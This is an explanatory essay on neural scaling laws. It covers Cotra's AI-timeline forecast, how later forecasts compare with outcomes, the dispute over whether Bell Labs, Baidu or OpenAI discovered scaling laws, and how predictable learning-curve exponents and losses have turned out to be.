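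2. At roughly 30 operations per parameter per second, such a model has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. With an exponent of 0.8, the scaling law gives about 10^13 data points.
4. If each data point takes 1,000 subjective seconds, or 17 minutes, training takes 10^16 × 1,000 × 10^13 = 10^32 operations.
5. In 2020, $1 million bought about 10^23 operations. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, so the 2025 run would have about 4 × 10^26 operations.
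6. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, that run is worth 1.6 × 10^27 operations with 2020 algorithms.
7. After 2025, spending doubles every two years. Together with cheaper hardware and better algorithms, that makes effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The remaining gap is about 60,000-fold, which takes 12 years to close, so the date is 2037.

The first and fourth steps show how much more computation it takes to train the model than to run it. A computer performing 10^16 operations per second could run the model at human speed but would need about 300 million years to train it.

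Cotra's calculation uses probability distributions for the compute requirement and caps each trend. It gives a 10% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, a median that Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Choosing the exponent for data

Baidu's study is one source for the exponent α. According to Shah's summary, Cotra started with theoretical results in which data grows in proportion to the number of parameters (α = 1), then adjusted α using two papers. The OpenAI paper suggested 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and the Baidu paper suggested 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to OpenAI's numbers and settled on a median of 0.8, with wide uncertainty.

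The two groups had asked different questions, and Cotra considered OpenAI's closer to the one a developer of transformative AI would face.

The calculation below shows the effect of this choice in the simplified chain. It changes only the exponent and keeps one point fixed from Cotra's median law, which implies about 100 billion data points for a model with a trillion parameters.

| Source of the exponent | α | Data points | Training compute | Year affordable |
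|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, allocation rule | 0.37 | 9 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^30 | 2035 |
| OpenAI, overfitting rule | 0.74 | 7 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^31 | 2037 |
| Cotra's median | 0.8 | 10^13 | 10^32 | 2037 |
| Learning theory | 1 | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^32 | 2039 |
| Baidu | 1.39 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^33 | 2041 |

Replacing the lowest exponent with the highest raises the compute requirement more than 300-fold but delays the date by only about six years, because effective compute grows quickly. Varying the horizon across the range Cotra considered, from one second to a billion seconds, moves the date by about 23 years in the same calculation. Cotra named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty.

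The six anchors' estimates of required compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that a range this wide should do little to reduce uncertainty about dates, but calls the report the most useful on the subject so far.

### The effect of DeepMind's correction

DeepMind's 2022 finding that data should grow in proportion to model size raised the exponent in Cotra's forecast to 1 and increased the data needed for models of every size above about a billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 data points, 600 times as many as in the chain above. This raises the computing requirement to 6 × 10^34 operations and moves the date from 2037 to about 2044.

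It may seem odd that a more efficient way to train models would delay a forecast. A better rule can only reduce the compute needed for a given loss, because developers could still follow OpenAI's rule. By the estimate in the previous section, the better rule would have reduced the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 by about 40%, equivalent to roughly half a year of growth at the rate in the chain.

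The two effects go in opposite directions because the forecaster holds a different quantity fixed in each. Cotra fixed model size by comparison with the brain, and under DeepMind's rule a model of that size needs more training data, which takes more compute. If the forecaster instead fixes the loss, the same rule reduces the compute needed to reach it.

Readers disagreed about how much Cotra should revise the forecast. One commenter on a forum post about the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Cotra's range for the exponent was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 or more. A commenter on Cotra's August 2022 post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, pointed out that extra data is hard for animals to get because they have to live longer to collect it. Evolution may therefore have favored large brains with little training. If so, an AI system could match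 a brain with fewer parameters and more data, and the estimate of model size in the second step is too high.

Cotra's own update moved the median from 2050 to 2040, so other considerations outweighed any delay from the extra data.

### Davidson's model and the Direct Approach

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff speeds, published in January 2023, added feedback to Cotra's framework. As AI automates more tasks, it also speeds up research on hardware and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can automate the next tasks sooner. The model was mainly meant to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the feedback also moved the forecast date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's additions concern the growth of effective compute,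 so a scaling law affects the result only through the estimate of how much compute full automation requires, as in Cotra's report.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), started from a model's loss rather than from the brain. If nobody could tell a model's text from a human expert's over the length of a whole scientific paper, the model could presumably do the expert's job of writing such papers. A model might do that job even if its text were still recognizable, so the compute needed for indistinguishable text is an upper estimate of the compute needed for the job.

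The link to the scaling law is the reducible loss, R, the part of the loss that more data and parameters can remove. In theory, R is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gets about whether the model or a human wrote a text. After k tokens the odds in favor of the right answer are about e^(kR), so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes

k = ln(100)/R ≈ 4.6/R tokens.

At a reducible loss of 0.05 nats, an ideal judge needs about 92 tokens to tell the model's text from a human's. Real judges are less perceptive, so the method multiplies this number by a slowdown factor. If a person needs 50 times as much text, the model can pass for human over about 4,600 tokens. To pass over a text ten times as long, its reducible loss has to fall to a tenth.

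The exponents then determine how much compute is needed. In DeepMind's original fit, with exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, a tenfold fall takes over 3 million times as much compute. With the corrected exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, it takes roughly 400,000 times as much. A summary posted with Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an outside explanation of the method, also reports that correcting the fit shortens the forecast. A small change in a fitted exponent matters more here than in Cotra's report because the law has to hold far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. For this reason, the same summary describes the Direct Approach as more a theoretical framework than a precise forecast.

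### Diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more general doubt in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. OpenAI's compute exponent of 0.050 then means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much compute. Ord notes that computer scientists would rarely consider a method practical if its resource requirements grew so steeply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each used about 70 times as much compute.

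Ord argues that better algorithms do not remove the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for every level of accuracy by the same factor and leave the steepness of the curve unchanged. He concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling" and considers DeepMind's version even worse, because its curve flattens on logarithmic axes.

Part of this steepness comes from measuring progress toward a loss of zero instead of toward the irreducible error. DeepMind's curve flattens because its formula includes that error. In the corrected version of the formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a million times.

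Ord also gives reasons why companies might rationally pay for larger training runs. When the laws appeared, the largest runs were cheap enough that a company could afford to make them thousands of times larger. The benefits might also grow much faster than the accuracy, especially if AI could eventually do a large share of human work or improve itself. Revenue since then supports this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had expected $90 billion by the end of that year.

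A forecaster still needs a way to predict useful abilities from loss, and researchers have had mixed success in predicting task scores from it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed type of training text. Since GPT-3, developers have also improved data quality and scaled up reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the compute a model uses while answering. These changes have worked well, but without equally clear scaling laws. Cotra avoided having to predict abilities from loss by assuming that a brain-sized model with enough training would be transformative. The Direct Approach avoids it by assuming that a perfect imitation of an expert is as useful as the expert.

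### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, there were five years of data to check Cotra's inputs against. That year, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, and Astral Codex Ten extended the comparison to Cotra's. Both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of compute, so they had roughly foreseen the boom in data centers. But they had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3 times. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

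Cotra had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet halved every 16 months, equivalent to 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because progress on the full range of skills a transformative model needs seemed likely to be slower than on one benchmark. Even without that adjustment, the forecast would have been far too slow. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component, and the blogger Nostalgebraist singled out this weakness in an early critique.

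When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the framework was sound and one input was bad. But the recalculation benefits from hindsight, and nobody can yet check the new date.

The error in OpenAI's allocation rule made the data requirement too small, which on its own would have made Cotra's forecast too early. The underestimate of algorithmic progress had a larger effect in the opposite direction, so her date was still too late.

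To estimate algorithmic progress in language models, researchers have fitted an additive scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. From that increase, they calculate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same loss. The estimate of effective compute therefore depends on a scaling law even where the original forecast did not use one.

Forecasts from other methods also mostly underestimated the pace of progress, though by varying amounts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median predictions for 2025 mostly good. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. Their prediction for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

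Todd's October 2026 scoring covers a longer period and shows larger errors. Todd's own prediction for FrontierMath, 32% by the end of 2026, was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

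Todd attributes the earlier mistakes partly to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Much of that acceleration came from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Cotra's framework measured only the compute used in training.

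## Why the 2020 paper got the credit

When Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, other groups had already made most of the claims that people now mean by "discovering scaling laws". The table compares the four main papers.

| | Bell Labs, 1993 | Baidu, 2017 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error follows a power law in data | Yes, for handwritten digits | Yes, in four application areas | Yes, for images and text | Yes, for text |
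| Small runs predict larger ones | Yes, for up to six times as much data | No reported test | Yes, for about 128 times as much compute | Partly, for models left out of a fit |
| Error follows a power law in model size and compute | No | No, but a law for the best model size | Model size only | Both |
| Rule for dividing compute | No | No | Derived but not tested | Yes, later corrected |
| Range of scale | Up to 60,000 images | Data sets up to 1,000 times the smallest | Networks at least 4,096 times the smallest | Networks about 2 million times the smallest |
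| Where it appeared | NIPS conference | Online preprint | ICLR conference | Online preprint |

The entry "partly" refers to a modest check. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law for model size without one-layer models or the largest models, which had not finished training. They report that the fitted line extrapolates well to both groups.

Only the OpenAI paper contains a measured power law for compute. Each of its other claims had appeared in at least one earlier paper, although the OpenAI paper covered a much wider range of scale. The two best-known papers are preprints and the two less famous ones appeared at leading conferences, so the place of publication does not explain the credit.

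The 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues came out four months before OpenAI's and already had a joint formula for data and model size, a successful extrapolation and a rule for dividing compute. OpenAI must therefore have earned the credit through something that Rosenfeld and colleagues lacked.

### Whom the papers cite

Hestness and colleagues knew the theory of the early 1990s well. They cite two papers by Haussler, three by Amari and his collaborators, and the statistical mechanics work of Seung and colleagues. They do not cite Cortes and colleagues, but they cite a later overview by Vapnik, one of Cortes's four co-authors at Bell Labs.

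"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) lists earlier experiments, starting with Banko and Brill in 2001 and continuing with Deep Speech 2 and the image study by Sun and colleagues. It omits the Bell Labs forecast, the earlier work closest to its purpose. The reason is unclear, since the Bell Labs paper cites some of the same theory.

Baidu's researchers wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to measure how error and model size scale across a broad range of applications and models. The Bell Labs paper does not contradict this careful claim, because it studied handwritten digits.

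Kaplan and colleagues do not cite Cortes and colleagues or any of the 1990s theorists. They do acknowledge their connection to Baidu's papers of 2017 and 2019, which they describe as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They credit Banko and Brill, and also Goodman, with early work that found power laws in dataset size. This is generous, because Banko and Brill described their accuracy curves as "log-linear" and Goodman did not fit a power law.

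The missing theory is most noticeable at the end of OpenAI's paper, where Kaplan and colleagues hope that someone will find a "statistical mechanics" to explain the regularities they had measured. Physicists had applied statistical mechanics to learning curves three decades earlier. Their work did not predict exponents as small as 0.076 or 0.095, so it would not have explained OpenAI's results, but it was an attempt at the kind of theory Kaplan and colleagues wanted.

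The Bell Labs paper was thus missing from accounts of scaling laws by 2017, before OpenAI wrote about them. Researchers elsewhere still knew it, and medical researchers used its formula in 2003 to plan the collection of tissue samples. A student thesis at Delft University of Technology credits Frey and Fisher with finding the power law first, although their work on decision trees appeared six years after the Bell Labs forecast.

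### What was new in OpenAI's paper

The simplest explanation for the credit is that OpenAI's paper contained more than the earlier work. It had a law for compute and a rule for allocating it, and its separate laws supported one another. From their formula for loss during training, Kaplan and colleagues derived an exponent of 0.054 for compute, close to the 0.050 they measured directly. They compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules.

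Unlike a learning curve, a compute law also lets a laboratory predict the loss it would reach with ten times the budget, and the accompanying rule gives the size of model to train. Baidu's two laws imply a similar compute exponent for word models, about 0.039, but a reader in 2017 would have had to derive it.

OpenAI's researchers also saw more significance in language modeling. Hestness and colleagues introduced language models as useful components of speech recognition and translation systems, while Kaplan and colleagues began from the observation that people can express and test most reasoning tasks in language. On that view, a lower loss may mean progress toward general intelligence as well as a better component, which makes the same curve far more interesting.

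The two papers clearly differ in these ways, but we can only infer how the differences affected the credit. The 2019 paper had a formula and a rule for allocating compute but didn't get the credit, which suggests that those were not enough by themselves. The accuracy of the 2020 paper's rule cannot explain the credit either, because DeepMind replaced that rule in 2022 and Kaplan and colleagues kept the credit.

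### GPT-3 four months later

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took roughly 260 times as much compute as the largest run in the scaling-law experiments.

OpenAI's compute law from January gives a loss of 1.76 nats for that budget. A formula from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern uses in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, gives 1.73 nats. The formula's exponent is 0.048, close to the earlier law's 0.050. The models learned from different text, so agreement within 2% may be partly luck, but the curve had clearly not flattened.

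GPT-3 was weaker evidence for the 2020 paper's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, because OpenAI trained a much smaller model on more text than the rule recommends for the amount of compute used.

GPT-3 impressed people mostly with abilities that the scaling laws had not predicted. It could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. Gwern writes that he knows of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that this would happen at this scale. Kaplan and colleagues had warned only that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Their paper looked farsighted after GPT-3 partly because of abilities they had not forecast.

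According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers showed remarkably little interest in GPT-3 in May, and the public noticed it only after OpenAI let a limited number of people use it. Gwern had read the scaling papers and still expected the curves to have started bending by 100 billion parameters, so it took GPT-3 to convince at least one attentive reader that they had not.

This explanation fits the 2019 paper. Rosenfeld and colleagues, like the Baidu team, had a formula but no famous model to go with it. The order of events and Gwern's change of mind are documented. It is still an inference that GPT-3 changed how the whole field assigned credit, though it has better support than the others.

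### Gwern's essay

*The Scaling Hypothesis* is named after an idea much stronger than any scaling law. The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a suitable network design, increasingly sophisticated behavior will emerge if they simply train ever larger networks.

Gwern connects this idea to scaling laws by arguing that the last small reductions in a language model's loss require the most understanding. Early in training, a model improves quickly by learning spelling and common words. Later improvements depend on rarer and harder things. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference.

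The essay puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. Baidu's researchers had set the same figure as a target in 2019 and treated reaching it as an engineering problem. Gwern argued that a model able to predict text that well would have to understand it, and could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

Gwern's essay overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. Gwern writes that the loss roughly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about 25%. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 10% to about 18%.

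Gwern's essay gives OpenAI far more credit than Baidu. Gwern reproduces OpenAI's graphs and presents the company as making a startup's bet on a truth that its rivals did not believe, but mentions Baidu's "early scaling paper" only briefly, in a passage on Chinese AI companies. A reader who learned about scaling from Gwern would therefore associate it mainly with OpenAI.

The number of people who did so is unknown, and the essay's influence on research papers is conjecture. Gwern did not expect much effect at the time, writing that the hypothesis was so unpopular that few organizations were likely to change their plans even after GPT-3.

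### From "learning curve" to "scaling law"

Earlier researchers also used other names for scaling laws. Cortes and colleagues called their paper "Learning Curves", and Hestness and colleagues wrote about learning curves and "scaling relationships". OpenAI put "scaling laws" in the title of its 2020 paper.

Müller and colleagues were already using the term "scaling laws" for neural networks around 1995, but OpenAI's 2020 paper made it the usual name. TIME wrongly credited OpenAI with coining the term in a November 21, 2024 article on whether AI progress was slowing. Anyone who now searches for the origin of "scaling laws" will find the 2020 paper more easily than papers about learning curves.

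The new name also had a practical justification. A paper about the effects of dataset size, model size and compute needed a broader term than "learning curve," which was already ambiguous and did not cover the last two.

The effect of the name is hard to separate from the effect of the content, because both changed in the same paper. The word "law" may also have suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. In their first caveat, Kaplan and colleagues say they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

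### People who moved from Baidu to OpenAI

At least three people worked on speech recognition or scaling at Baidu and on scaling laws at OpenAI. The best known, Dario Amodei, co-wrote Deep Speech 2 at Baidu, and Kaplan and colleagues say he provided guidance throughout their project.

Rewon Child helped develop the transformer code for the OpenAI paper. Child had earlier co-written a speech recognition paper with several members of the Deep Speech 2 team. Hestness and colleagues modeled one of their two speech networks on the designs in that speech recognition paper.

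Heewoo Jun, one of nine authors on the 2017 Baidu study, is the most direct link between that study and OpenAI's scaling work. The references of *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) list Jun as a co-author of OpenAI's second major scaling paper, "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" (October 2020). Jun was not an author of the first.

The people Kaplan and colleagues thank for comments on drafts include Jack Clark, who had written about the Baidu study in the newsletter *Import AI* in 2017.

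These connections show that OpenAI's researchers knew of Baidu's work and shared some of its experience, but they are not evidence that OpenAI took the idea of a compute law from Baidu, which had not published one.

Some of the OpenAI authors, including Amodei and Kaplan, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Their prominence may have helped keep the 2020 paper famous, but there is no direct evidence for this. It had the opposite effect at least once, when Amodei's recollections of Baidu on a November 2024 podcast drew public attention to the rival claim.

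### What Baidu did with its result

The published record only partly supports another common explanation, that Baidu found the law and failed to use it. In 2019, Baidu's researchers planned a language model about 16 times the size of GPT-2, but their paper contains only the plan.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu suggested that the different exponents they measured could help companies decide which applications would gain most from faster hardware. Judged only by the exponents, language modeling came last, so Baidu had a reason to invest in images or speech instead.

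OpenAI's exponent for language was almost as small, so its curve was no more encouraging. Its researchers differed in thinking that small reductions in language loss could be worth very large amounts of compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas already existed and that the missing piece, besides data and compute, was conviction.

Gwern offers a different reason for Baidu's inaction: Chinese companies could earn so much from surveillance and online commerce that they neglected other areas. He gives no evidence about Baidu's decisions, and his reason does not explain similar behavior in the United States. Gwern himself says Google had the hardware, money and people to build a model like GPT-3 and had not done so either, so OpenAI was the exception, not Baidu.

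### The debate of late 2024

The question of who discovered scaling laws first reached the general press in late 2024. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a garbled copy of a news report, describes a revived debate over whether Baidu laid the theoretical groundwork for large AI models before OpenAI. The article's main evidence is Amodei's recollection of working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014.

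That recollection is weak evidence for Baidu's claim because it describes only an informal impression. The 2017 paper, which had been public for seven years, is much better evidence. "Theoretical groundwork" is also the wrong description, because Hestness and colleagues stressed that existing theory could not explain their exponents and asked others to find a theory that could.

TIME gave a clearer account. It credited Baidu with showing in 2017 that more data and computing power brought mathematically predictable improvements, and OpenAI with noticing the same trend in 2020. This gives Baidu slightly too much credit and OpenAI too little, because Baidu's researchers measured the effects of data and model size, but only OpenAI fitted a law for compute.

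The Baidu researchers had presented their work more modestly. In the announcement republished by ETF Trends, they said they hoped their findings would "spark a broader conversation in the deep learning community".

Headlines about "China's Baidu" are also misleading about where the research came from. Baidu is based in Beijing and paid for the work, but the study grew out of its Silicon Valley AI Lab in Sunnyvale, California, about an hour's drive from OpenAI in San Francisco. The paper lists its authors' affiliation only as "Baidu Research," so it does not establish where each of them worked.

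It is fair to say that Baidu published before OpenAI. But treating this as a contest between Chinese and American science makes little sense, because some people worked for both companies and the two laboratories belonged to the same local research community.

### Four ways to assign the credit

Supporters of OpenAI can argue that a law becomes important when it connects the quantities people control to the result they want. Kaplan and colleagues did this for data, model size and compute together, over a far wider range than anyone before them. OpenAI then trained a model whose loss was close to what the law predicted. Even the researchers who corrected the rule for dividing compute between model size and data were working on a question that the 2020 paper had made central. The main objection is that Rosenfeld and colleagues had already asked how to divide compute, and their formula was closer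 to the one DeepMind later used.

If the discovery is that scaling works across deep learning, Baidu has the better claim. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws for translation, language, images and speech, and showed that the best model size also grew predictably. Two years later, Kaplan and colleagues had measured only language, and only conjectured that similar laws would hold for images, audio and video. Baidu's claim is weaker on prediction, because the team did not report testing a forecast on a much larger run.

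Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs were the first to use the method, making a forecast from small runs and then checking it with a full one. They also included a constant for irreducible error, which OpenAI left out of its main formulas and DeepMind restored. But they studied only handwritten digits, and neither Baidu nor OpenAI cites them, so there is no sign that their paper led to the later ones. Their claim is therefore strong only if credit goes to whoever was first rather than to whoever started the modern work.

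A fourth view is that no single group discovered scaling laws. Power laws are common in statistics, and Kaplan and colleagues mention examples from density estimation and random forests. Different teams extended the idea to real networks, new applications, model size and compute, sometimes without knowing of one another. This view fits the dates best, but it can understate how much harder some steps were than others. Fitting a curve to a few digit classifiers took far less work than measuring a compute law over eight orders of magnitude.

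Recent papers also disagree about where the research began. Some treat OpenAI's paper as the foundation, Caballero and colleagues go back to Bell Labs, and others say that Baidu laid the foundation in 2017 and OpenAI soon after. Crediting Baidu corrects the most common omission, but a history that begins in 2017 still leaves out the Bell Labs forecast, which Baidu's paper didn't cite either.

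## How predictable scaling turned out to be

The title of Baidu's 2017 paper calls deep learning scaling "predictable". Researchers can try to predict four things about scaling: the shape of a learning curve, its exponent, the loss of a larger model, and what that model will be able to do. They have predicted loss well, but their record on shape and abilities is mixed, and for decades theory gave the wrong exponents.

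### The shape of the curve

Viering and Loog reviewed several decades of experiments and found that no single formula describes all learning curves. Most studies that compared formulas favored a power law, usually with a constant for irreducible error. But one study of decision trees on 121 data sets found that an exponential curve fit best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. On an exponential curve, each equal-sized batch of additional data removes the same percentage of the reducible error, so the error falls much faster than under a power law.

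Viering and Loog considered the power law no more than a good candidate for deep networks. They pointed out that the Baidu team had not compared it with other formulas or measured how well it fit.

More data can also make a model worse. In one pattern, called peaking, the error falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again. Some linear classifiers peak when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of measurements in each example, because their estimates are least stable at that point. In another pattern, called dipping, the error rises and never recovers. Dipping can occur when training minimizes one measure of error and the researcher reports another.

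Viering and Loog give a simple example of a temporary rise in expected loss. A learner who treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin is fair, that is the best possible prediction. After one flip lands heads, the learner raises the probability to 2/3, and the expected loss on the next flip rises from 0.69 to 0.75 nats. It returns to 0.69 only after many more flips.

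In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), Yan, Mohr and Viering measured how common such curves are by building a database of learning curves for standard methods on 265 data sets. They averaged each curve over 25 splits of the data and called it ill-behaved if the error rose significantly between any two training-set sizes, or if the curve significantly violated diminishing returns. On the 72 most carefully selected data sets, 14.3% of the curves were ill-behaved. The error rose somewhere on 11.1% of all the curves, and on 7.1% it was significantly higher at the end than at some earlier point. Up to 5% of the curves could be false alarms, so the true share of ill-behaved curves may be closer to a tenth.

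The rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Putting all the inputs on a common scale removed most of the neural networks' irregularities, and some of their peaks came from the way batch size interacted with the amount of data.

These results provide little direct evidence about large language models, because the data sets were small tables and Yan and colleagues used default settings without retuning them at each size. But they suggest that a smooth curve depends partly on good training. Baidu's researchers also had to retune their networks as the data grew to keep the measurements on a power law.

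### Why theory could not supply the exponents

The theories of the early 1990s mostly gave exponents of 0.5 or 1, far above those that Baidu and OpenAI measured for language. Hutter explains that almost any model with a fixed number of parameters has one of these exponents once it has many more examples than parameters. Its errors then come from random variation in the sample, which shrinks as 1/√n for n examples. The exponent is 0.5 or 1 depending on how the loss responds to these errors. Hutter conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unlimited complexity, so that there is always more to learn.

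Hutter's toy model shows how this can happen. The learner memorizes the label of every item it has seen and makes a mistake on every new one. After n examples, it has probably seen the items that occur more often than once in n draws and missed most of the rarer ones. Its error is therefore roughly the combined probability of the rare items. Suppose the item with rank i in frequency has a probability proportional to 1/i^(1+a). The error then falls with an exponent of

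a / (1 + a).

The exponent is 0.5 if a is 1 but only 0.09 if a is 0.1, because rare items then make up a much larger share of the data. The model shows that a small exponent needs no elaborate mechanism, but it cannot predict the exponent of a real network, because a real network generalizes to items it has never seen.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri and colleagues derive small exponents from geometry. If the data vary in d independent directions and a network's error on a new example depends on the distance to the nearest training example, the exponent is proportional to 1/d, because halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data. For smooth functions they expect an exponent of about 4/d, which is 1 for four dimensions and 0.1 for forty. The same theory gives an exponent of 1 for a small network with abundant data, as Amari and Murata had found.

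Networks trained on artificial data with a known number of dimensions followed the 4/d rule. Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship as "less clear" on standard image collections. They also had to estimate the number of dimensions from the internal representations of trained networks, so nobody could have used the rule to predict an exponent before training a network.

### Deriving an exponent from text

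Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made the first quantitative prediction of the data exponent for modern language models on real text. They reason that more data mainly lets a model make use of words further back. The derivation has four steps:

1. Tokens that are close together in a text are more strongly related than tokens far apart. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the relationship falls as n^−β.
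2. A model with P training tokens can estimate these relationships only to within random noise of about 1/√P. It can therefore detect them only up to the distance where n^−β equals 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/(2β)).
3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^−γ.
4. If the model quickly learns to use all the text within its reach, its reducible loss is the uncertainty left at that distance. Putting the distance from the second step into the third gives a loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

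The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), and it contains no constants fitted to the learning curve.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text lets a model use context about 3.7 times as long and lowers its reducible loss by 35%. The predictions agreed well with the learning curves of transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch. They also checked the fourth step and found that the loss at short distances fell faster than the overall loss, as the derivation requires. They expect that step to fail for shallow networks and for models that count word sequences, so the exponent would depend on the type of model.

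The prediction still depends partly on trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated β by counting pairs of tokens, but counting every long sequence is impossible, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. Different types of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Still, a researcher who wants to use the formula for a new kind of text first has to train at least one good model on it.

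The tests also covered relationships over only a few tens of tokens, while current models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The theory does not cover the exponents for model size or compute. Power-law scaling may have more than one cause, since other researchers have observed it with artificial data that contained no power laws.

Forecasters can take an exponent from earlier experiments instead of deriving it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published exponents for compute and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05 when the formula has no term for irreducible error. When the formula includes that term, the exponent for the reducible loss is about 0.154. The exponents are therefore fairly stable across studies of language models, but a forecaster who uses an exponent from one formula in the other will be badly wrong.

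### The loss of a larger model

The strongest evidence comes from forecasts that researchers made before they knew the result, as the Bell Labs group did with its enlarged LeNet. OpenAI did this on a much larger scale for GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers fitted a power law, plus a constant for irreducible error, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

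OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any of the run's partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate. The company also said it had developed its infrastructure and training methods specifically to behave predictably at different scales. The success is therefore evidence about carefully controlled training. Other laboratories could not check it because the models and code were private.

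More open tests followed in 2026. Delphi is a series of language models for scaling research, the largest of which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Its developers registered a forecast of that model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the full run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar test in particle physics. The researchers fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute as any in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at worst.

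Small percentage errors in loss can be misleading, because loss changes slowly with compute. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the loss corresponds to a 22% error in the compute needed to reach it. But 300 times as much compute should lower the loss by about 25%, so an error of 0.2% is still tiny compared with the change the Delphi team had to predict.

Leaving out the constant for irreducible error can make a forecast badly wrong. In a test on existing models, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a power law without this constant predicted a loss 0.5 nats too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Adding it cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to about 6% for one model family and about 10% for another.

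Increasing the number of constants in the formula from two to three reduced its error on the large models, but increasing it to five raised the error again, even though the fit to the small models improved both times. A close fit to small runs is therefore a poor guide to which formula will forecast best.

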